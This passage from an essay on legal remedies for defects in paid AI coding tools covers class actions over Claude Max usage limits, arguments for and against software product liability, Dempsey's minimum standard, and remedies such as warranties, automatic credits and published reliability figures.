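The FTC's case also shows the advantages regulators have over subscribers. An agency doesn't have to find a plaintiff who programs as a hobby, or persuade a judge that thousands of customers belong in one class. It can also ask a court to stop the advertising, which helps future buyers even if earlier ones get no money.

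### Proving a loss for the whole class

Kahn's case suits a class action better than Pascual's because everyone who bought a Max plan saw much the same statement, so a court can decide once for all of them whether it would mislead a reasonable consumer. The weekly limits were also the same for everyone on a plan, while the effect of the deletion bug depended on each person's habits.

Advertising law also applies more easily to a deliberate limit than to a bug. Anthropic knew about the weekly limits when it sold the plans, but it did not know about the deletion bug until its engineers found it. A subscriber suing over the bug would therefore have to prove that reasonable care would have revealed it earlier. Pascual's complaint about the peak-hour rule is the one most like Kahn's, because Anthropic chose the rule and could have told new customers about it before they paid.

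But Kahn's proposed class still contains people in different positions. It includes everyone in the United States who has bought a Max plan on Anthropic's website or desktop app since 9 April 2025. No weekly limit applied for more than four months after that date, so someone who bought Max 20x in May 2025 and left in July received what the advertisement promised. Anyone who bought then and stayed beyond August can complain that Anthropic later reduced the plan, but that is a different grievance from being misled at the time of purchase. Many other subscribers have never come near the limit. They could argue that they paid extra for capacity that did not exist, and Anthropic would reply that they never needed it.

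The amount of any refund is just as uncertain. One method is to reduce the price in proportion to the missing usage:

Max 20x: $200 × (1 − 6 ÷ 20) = $140 a month

Max 5x: $100 × (1 − 3.5 ÷ 5) = $30 a month

These sums are far larger than the few dollars that a month of slightly worse answers would justify. Kahn's complaint goes further and counts everything subscribers paid for the plans as damages, which seems excessive because they received several times the usage of Pro.

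The subscribers complain that they did not get what Anthropic advertised, and advertising can be misleading even when the plan is a good bargain. Anthropic can argue that heavy users lost nothing, since a $200 subscriber can consume computing that would cost $600 to $1,500 at the prices developers pay, according to PYMNTS's *Claude Max Customer Sues Anthropic Over Usage Limits*. It is more relevant to compare the plan with what subscribers would otherwise have bought. By Kahn's figures, ten Pro plans would have cost the same $200 and provided two-thirds more weekly usage than Max 20x, though switching between ten accounts would have been a nuisance.

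Better information would have prevented much of this dispute. Anthropic shows subscribers the percentage of the weekly limit they have used, but Kahn alleges that it never states the limit in tokens, hours or requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max* points out that Anthropic's business plans include detailed spending caps and usage reports, so the company evidently can measure usage in a form customers understand. The plans' current names, Max and Ultra, no longer include the multiples.

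### Suits against other vendors

Subscribers have also sued over competition rather than defects. In September 2026, four of them accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the maker of Grok of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that their case rests on the companies' public statements. According to Levine's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (2026), people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Google's AI plans may belong to the proposed class, but no court had approved it by 3 October. The subscribers would have to prove both an agreement and a loss from it, which means estimating how good today's models would otherwise have been, a much harder task than comparing 6 with 20.

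In a separate case, ChatGPT users accuse Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud computing. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, a judge dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration.

OpenAI's and Cursor's terms ban class actions, but Anthropic's consumer terms do not. A Codex or Cursor subscriber with the same complaint as Kahn would probably have to pursue it alone, for a sum too small to interest most lawyers. Anthropic's prominence in lawsuits over the value of a subscription therefore does not show that its customers get a worse deal.

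## Should software defects be treated like defective goods?

Pascual and Kahn have to fit their complaints into laws about contracts and advertising. Someone who buys a faulty toaster usually has a simpler claim, and many people think that buyers of software should have it too. Their argument has four premises:

1. People who pay for software are paying for a working product.
2. The law gives buyers of goods a remedy when the goods don't work.
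3. Software does not differ from goods in any way that justifies giving its buyers less.
4. Making sellers liable would improve software at an acceptable cost.

### A complaint from 1999

The technology journalist Mark Minasi made the argument to a general audience in *The Software Conspiracy*, published in October 1999 according to Kirkus Reviews. He preferred the word "defect" to the milder "bug". A 2001 column, *Author says we have a right to expect well-made software*, reports his view that people accept design faults in software that they would not accept in a toaster. He also complained that software companies often showed customers the terms only after payment.

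Minasi's most serious claim was that vendors already knew about 90% of the bugs customers reported when they released the product. If so, most of those bugs reached customers because a company decided to sell the product anyway, not because its engineers had missed them. The figure is too old to be evidence about AI coding tools, but the distinction between known and unknown bugs still matters. Minasi advised readers to help test unfinished software and to press vendors for improvements. A reviewer at SQLServerCentral agreed with the message and urged people to write to Congress, but thought Minasi often seemed to be whining.

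Advocates of liability also appeal to the history of physical goods. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) that manufacturers once used disclaimers like those in today's software terms, until American courts invalidated them in the mid-20th century.

The best-known case is *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960). Helen Henningsen was driving a ten-day-old Plymouth when the steering failed and she hit a wall. The sales contract promised only to replace defective parts and excluded every other warranty. New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to enforce the exclusion, partly because the big American car makers all used the same form, so a buyer could not get better terms elsewhere. People who subscribe to coding tools also have little chance of finding better terms elsewhere.

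But Henningsen was injured, and the courts' change of mind mainly helped injured people. If goods simply don't work, sellers in most American states can still exclude the implied warranty, as the makers of coding tools do. The second premise is therefore only partly true in the United States. It is true in Europe, New Zealand and Australia, where consumers also have quality rights in software, so the dispute there is more about enforcing those rights than creating them.

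Around the time of Minasi's book, the drafters of a model state law called UCITA tried to strengthen software disclaimers. Koopman (2018), in *A Fire Code for Software?*, recalls that the law would have made these disclaimers enforceable even where they conflicted with consumers' usual rights. The law's supporters could not find a legal distinction between ordinary computers and computers inside other products. A car maker might therefore have been able to refuse even mechanical repairs under warranty. Only Virginia and Maryland adopted the law.

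In March 2023 the Biden administration called for legislation to stop software companies with market power from "fully disclaiming liability by contract" (quoted in Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers*). Little had changed by November 2025, according to *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025).

The argument still has supporters. NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general, has published an article suggesting that new consumer laws could override software terms. *Broken by design* (Maric, 2026) applies Minasi's argument to AI. It compares a microwave that doesn't heat food, for which the buyer has recourse, with accounting software that gets the sums wrong, where the license often excludes claims for the resulting losses.

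### What buyers think they are paying for

Some buyers may prefer a fast, cheap and imperfect tool. Jane Chong explains in Lawfare's *Bad Code* that people tolerate defective software because it works most of the time, arrives sooner and has more features. A programmer might well choose a tool that flickers but runs this week's best model over a steady one that runs last year's.

Programmers can make a real choice to accept faults in exchange for frequent updates only if they know about the faults. Vendors do not publish failure rates, and buyers cannot inspect a model or test thousands of sessions before they subscribe. A vendor could test this preference by offering two versions at the same price, one that changes every few days and one that changes only after longer testing, with the known faults of each listed. If most people chose the first, the objection that customers prefer frequent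 updates would be convincing. At present, the vendors' terms disclaim warranties of quality for everyone, including people who would have preferred the second version.

A "working product" also doesn't have to be perfect. If a refrigerator keeps food cold but its display flickers, the owner can reasonably expect a repair, or a small price reduction if the repair never comes, but hardly a full refund. Holding a coding tool to the same standard would not require much of the vendor. The display is arguably more important in a coding tool, because the user reads every answer and proposed change on it, while a refrigerator's owner can ignore the display for weeks.

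A subscriber to an AI coding tool can cancel at the end of the month, whereas a refrigerator's owner has already paid in full and may be stuck with it for ten years. This difference favors the tool's vendor, but canceling does not recover the money already spent, and it helps only if another tool is better.

### Complexity and faults nobody could find

Large programs always contain faults, but physical goods are imperfect too, so this alone does not rule out liability, although critics sometimes treat it as decisive. In Pell and Dempsey (2024), *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability*, Jim Dempsey, a policy adviser at Stanford, gives the example of lawnmowers. A mower with a harmless blade could not cut grass, so the safety rules instead require a control that stops the blade within three seconds. Schneier, in *On Software Liabilities*, makes a similar point about restaurants, which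 are responsible for some cases of food poisoning even though they cannot remove every risk of it.

Jeff Williams, a software security specialist quoted in Resilient Cyber's *Software*, raises a more difficult objection. He argues that every type of flaw ranges from "completely obvious to insanely complex", so the type alone does not show whether the developer was careless. This is a good reason not to make a company pay for all the harm caused by a well-hidden mistake.

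Software's complexity is a poor reason for the company to keep the full price. Under European quality rules, a shop that unknowingly sells a broken refrigerator still has to put it right, because the buyer has not received what they paid for. The same reasoning applies to a bug that nobody could have found. Complexity also doesn't excuse a fault the company already knows about, and Anthropic knew about the flicker for months.

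### Repairs by remote update

Vendors can repair software remotely at little cost, but buyers may still need legal remedies when repairs are slow. Suppose a new car won't start in cold weather, and the manufacturer fixes it with a remote update. The owner has little to complain about if the fix arrives in two days, but if it takes five weeks, the owner has lost five weeks' use of the car.

Musser notes that most bugs cost almost nothing to fix once they are found. Finding them is expensive, and a company that can send out a fix at any time may be tempted to leave that work to its customers. Remote repair may therefore lead to more faults at release, even though each is fixed sooner.

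Updates can also make a product worse. In 2017 Apple released an update that slowed older iPhones with worn batteries and did not tell their owners. It later paid hundreds of millions of dollars in settlements and fines. Intel closed a security hole with an update that slowed some of its processors by as much as 50%, according to customers who sued. Musser reports that a court dismissed their negligence claims because their loss was purely economic. Apple's secrecy probably explains much of the difference, since it let customers and regulators claim deception regardless of how well the phones worked.

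American car makers must notify owners of a safety defect even if they can fix it with a remote update. A similar rule for coding tools would have required Anthropic to tell Claude Code subscribers in March 2026 why their sessions were becoming forgetful, but only if the company had already discovered the fault.

### The customer's own computer

A coding tool may work on one computer and flicker on another. Ten terminals, three operating systems and five versions of each terminal already make 150 combinations, and no vendor can test them all thoroughly.

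Sellers of physical goods face a simpler version of the compatibility problem. A toaster made for American sockets may fail in Europe, but the label states the voltage, and the seller is responsible only if the toaster fails at that voltage. Software makers also test their products on a limited set of systems and tell customers which ones are suitable. A fair rule would make them responsible for failures on the systems they list, and require them to give customers a clear list before the sale.

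The rule would need a limit, because a vendor could reduce its liability by listing very few supported systems. A reader of Schneier's blog feared that a company would cover losses only for customers who bought all their equipment from the company. One solution is to treat any common system as supported unless the vendor clearly excludes it before the customer pays. If Anthropic excluded the standard macOS terminal, for example, many programmers would at least know to look elsewhere.

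### A tool that is right 95% of the time

A language model's output varies by nature, unlike a toaster's. Maric cites a 2024 preprint for the argument that any language model used as a general problem solver must sometimes give false answers. Even if that is true, it does not determine how often a particular tool should be allowed to be wrong or who should bear the cost of its errors.

Seeds are a better comparison. If a seller promises that 95% of the seeds in a packet will germinate, a gardener who plants 100 can complain if 40 fail, but not if five do. Similarly, if a vendor advertises a coding tool as right 95% of the time and it is, one wrong answer is not a defect, because the customer got what the vendor described.

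The vendor would also have to say what the figure measures. If a job takes 20 steps, and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A customer who expected 95% of jobs to succeed would be badly disappointed. The percentage also does not distinguish a misspelled label from a deleted database. A vendor could not fairly count the deleted database as part of the promised 5% of errors unless it had said that errors might include such losses.

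One customer would struggle to show that a vendor's claim of 95% accuracy was false. Suppose that customers complain only after ten or more failures in 100 tasks. A tool that is right 95% of the time would fail that often by bad luck in about 3% of such trials. A tool that is right only 90% of the time would do so in about 55%, so nearly half of its customers would not complain. The vendor has far more data than any customer, which is a good reason to make it prove any percentage it advertises.

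None of these differences justifies exempting software completely. Variable output affects what counts as a defect, and complexity affects how much a seller should pay. The third premise is therefore true of repairs and refunds, but less clearly true of compensation for all the losses a fault causes.

### What liability would cost

The NAAG article concedes that software "might" cost more if vendors faced product liability. How much more depends on which losses they would have to pay for. Suppose a bad update stops a tool for one day, and a million subscribers on $100 plans each lose eight hours of work worth $100 an hour.

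Lost work: 1,000,000 × 8 × $100 = $800 million

Refund for the day: 1,000,000 × $100 ÷ 30 ≈ $3.3 million

Compensation for the lost work would cost 240 times as much as the refund and could ruin a smaller company.

*The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software* (Musser, 2025) explains why software carries a greater risk of liability overexposure than most products. All customers run the same code, so one mistake can affect them all at once, and their losses can spread to people who never bought the product. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and caused about $10 billion in losses. Because a few companies dominate many software markets, bankrupting one might also leave its customers less safe.

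A limit on compensation is hard to design. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created, proposed a limit of 15% of the developer's annual revenue. If the limit applied to each customer separately and 425 large customers sued, the total could reach 425 × 15%, or 6,375% of annual revenue. If it applied to all of them together, the first customers to win might use up the full amount and leave nothing for the others. Musser suggests letting the developer bring all the claims into one class action, in which a court would divide a limited fund among the victims.

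Refunds, which can't exceed what customers paid, don't need such a limit.

Liability might also favor large companies. If every vendor had to spend $2 million a year on testing records and legal advice, a company with two million subscribers would pay $1 per subscriber, while one with 10,000 would pay $200. Refunds do not have this effect because they rise and fall with a company's sales. This concern is therefore a better argument against compulsory paperwork than against refunds.

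Free, open-source software presents a different problem, because its developers receive no payment from which to compensate anyone. *Design questions in the software liability debate* (Hamin, Brackett and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 123 writings on liability for insecure software. According to Musser, none of them favored making open-source developers liable. A refund rule would exempt these developers automatically because, as another reader of Schneier's blog observed, a full refund for Linux would be $0.

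But an exemption for all open-source code would be too broad. The harnesses of Codex and Gemini CLI are open source, and people pay to use Codex with OpenAI's models. If the exemption depended on the license, OpenAI could escape responsibility for Codex's interface while Anthropic remained responsible for Claude Code's. It should depend instead on whether the customer paid the company. Musser reaches a similar result by proposing to treat software development as a profession, like law, in which practitioners owe reasonable care mainly to their own clients, because clients cannot judge the work themselves.

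Under his proposal, a customer would have to show, usually with the help of expert witnesses, that the vendor had been careless. That might be worthwhile for a business that lost its database, but not for a subscriber who is owed $5 for flicker.

### Dempsey's minimum standard

The best-known recent American proposal is Dempsey's *Standards for Software Liability*, published in January 2024. It has three parts:

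- A minimum standard would list flaws that no product should contain, such as default passwords. A company whose product contained one would be liable almost automatically.
- For other flaws, a court would ask whether the company had rejected a reasonable alternative design that was safer and not much more expensive.
- A safe harbor would protect companies that followed good development practices but still missed a flaw that was hard to detect.

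Dempsey would base the minimum standard on a list of 934 common software weaknesses kept by MITRE, a research organization that works mostly for the American government. He estimates that two or three dozen of them, or perhaps a hundred, would go into the standard. A government agency would choose them, and private parties would enforce the standard through lawsuits. He expects most of these suits to be between businesses.

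Dempsey designed the proposal for security, and it would need major changes to cover the faults described here. He would make a company liable only if somebody exploited a flaw and caused harm. Flicker and accidental file deletion by an agent would not qualify, because no attacker was involved.

This restriction is common in such proposals, and Musser shows that it can have odd effects. In 2017, Russian state hackers slipped malicious code into accounting software made by Linkos Group, a Ukrainian company. The resulting attack, NotPetya, caused about as much damage as CrowdStrike's faulty update. Most proposals could make Linkos liable even though it probably could not have stopped the hackers. CrowdStrike, which seems to have skipped basic tests, would escape liability.

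Making companies liable only for security flaws could make ordinary faults more common. The Solarium Commission would have given companies 90 days to fix a known security flaw. On day 89, a company would have a strong reason to release a rushed fix even if it made the product freeze, because the company would be liable for the flaw but not for the freezes.

A version of Dempsey's list for coding tools might prohibit deleting files outside the project folder without confirmation, waiting indefinitely for a server, and losing a saved session. These rules would be easy to check. A rule against flicker would be harder to write, but it could forbid a tool from moving the reader's place in the text unless the reader asks.

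The safe harbor is less promising. Anthropic's faulty change of March 2026 passed all the company's checks, so it would probably have qualified for protection. The standard for good practice is also unsettled. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) argues that the frameworks of NIST, the American standards agency, avoid concrete measures and outcomes. Dempsey criticizes NIST's framework for secure software for the same reason, since it lets a developer define its own risks and then check that it has dealt with them. A safe harbor for refunds would be especially hard to justify, because a careful vendor can still supply a tool that doesn't work.

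### Six remedies compared

The table shows what each proposed remedy would probably do about four kinds of fault.

| Remedy | Flicker | Freezes | Silent regressions | Data loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempsey's standard, adapted to ordinary faults | Little | Could require time limits | Little, if the safe harbor applies | Could require confirmation before deletion |
| Existing consumer laws | Repair or a small price reduction | The same, or cancellation in some countries | Hard for a customer to prove | Often no compensation for work files |
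| Compulsory minimum warranty | Repair by a deadline | Repair by a deadline | Helps if it covers loss of quality | Refund, but rarely the value of the data |
| Automatic credits | Possible, if the vendor counts faults | Works well for measured failures | Only with regular quality tests | Far too small |
| Published reliability figures | Allow comparison | Allow comparison | Would reveal a drop | Useful only with very large samples |
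| Competition | Works if rivals are better | Works if rivals are better | Weak, because users can't see the cause | Comes too late |

OpenAI and Anysphere already promise businesses that their products will broadly match their documentation, and a compulsory warranty would extend that promise to individuals. Dempsey rejects the warranty approach because nobody knows what "merchantable" software is, and he expects courts to need decades to decide. That is a fair objection to a vague warranty, but a more specific one could require vendors to fix any reproducible fault in a documented feature within 60 days or reduce the price until they do.

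The warranty should also cover a material drop in quality after an update, because documentation rarely states how good a model's answers will be. Ball opposes extending liability to traditional software, but he is open to minimum terms for AI contracts, like those governments already set for insurance. Vendors could then compete by offering better terms.

Hardly anyone files a claim for a few dollars, and automatic credits solve that problem. For example, if a vendor with a million subscribers at $20 a month owed each of them a 5% credit for every month that a display fault continued, it would credit them a total of $1 million a month.

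Automatic credit: 1,000,000 × $20 × 0.05 = $1 million a month

If one subscriber in 1,000 claims: 1,000 × $20 × 0.05 = $1,000 a month

A team of ten engineers might cost $300,000 a month. With the automatic credit, the vendor would save money by assigning the team to the repair. The individual claims would hardly affect its decision.

The weakness of credits is that vendors would measure their own faults. A company that pays for recorded faults has a reason to record fewer of them or define them narrowly. GitHub, for example, leaves degraded performance out of its uptime calculation. Credits would therefore need published definitions and outside checks.

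Published figures would also make the other remedies work better. A customer could use them to prove a breach of warranty or choose a more reliable tool. They would be especially useful for detecting silent regressions, if the vendor ran the same tasks after every update and published the scores even when they fell.

No single remedy deals with all four faults. Credits and a minimum warranty suit flicker and freezes, and published tests suit regressions. For data loss, a few compulsory safeguards seem better than compensation, because a lost year of work may be irreplaceable.

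### Does liability improve quality?

There is little direct evidence for the fourth premise, because software companies have rarely been liable. The closest research Musser cites concerns American limits on compensation for medical malpractice. If liability makes doctors more careful, such limits should make patients less safe.

A study of Texas by Silver, Hyman and Black found that limits on liability neither increased the number of doctors nor lowered costs. Matsa found that limits attracted more doctors, but only in rural areas. Another study found that they made insurance markets more stable. Galasso and Luo found that limits reduced the incentive to develop new medical devices, which suggests that liability can encourage some kinds of innovation as well as discourage others.

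These results give the fourth premise some support, but doctors usually harm one patient at a time, and the injuries are physical. A software company facing millions of small claims may respond differently. It might test more, or it might just write more warnings.

European consumers have had legal rights over the quality of digital services since 2022, yet Claude Code still flickered for many months in 2025 and 2026. This suggests that such rights don't guarantee a quick repair, perhaps because so few people use them over small sums. The rights may still have helped, since nobody knows how the tool would have developed without them.

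Developers may also respond to pressures other than the law. Musser cites a study of Firefox which found that developers dealt with security bugs faster than performance bugs, although they faced little liability for either. The likely reasons are professional habit and the greater danger of security bugs. If so, public reliability figures might make ordinary faults more embarrassing and so improve coding tools, even without the threat of lawsuits.

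More testing would not remove every fault. Maric cites a 2002 NIST estimate that software defects cost the American economy $59.5 billion a year and that better testing could avoid about a third of that. The estimate is old, but if the proportion is still roughly right, most of the cost would remain. Customers of careful companies would therefore still need remedies.

### Do users leave over faults?

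Competition could make new laws unnecessary if people left faulty tools. Some do, such as the programmer who chose Codex because of Claude Code's flicker. The AI Downside's *'The Claude Pro Is Consumed Within an Hour'* (2026) collects comments from people who had left Claude or Cursor, or cut back their plans, and moved to Codex or the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Most of the commenters complained about price and usage limits. Others mentioned unannounced model changes and unreliable desktop apps. One user reached a Claude usage limit in about ten minutes and subscribed to Codex to finish a project. The user later took OpenAI's $200 plan and downgraded from Claude's Max plan to Pro. A site that documents the harms of AI chose these comments from a programmers' forum, so they aren't evidence of how many people switch or how many stay despite the same problems.

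Even so, a customer who leaves or downgrades can cost a vendor much more than a legal remedy would. A subscriber who moves from the $100 monthly Claude plan to the $20 one reduces Anthropic's income by $960 over a year. A price reduction for five weeks in which the tool lost a fifth of its value would be only about $23. When a fault is obvious and a rival does better, the fear of losing customers should be a stronger incentive than the legal remedy.

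The threat of losing customers puts less pressure on a vendor when users cannot identify the fault, as with the lost reasoning in spring 2026, or when the vendor has more demand than it can serve, as OpenAI did in September. A company that is turning customers away loses little when a dissatisfied one leaves, because another will soon replace them.
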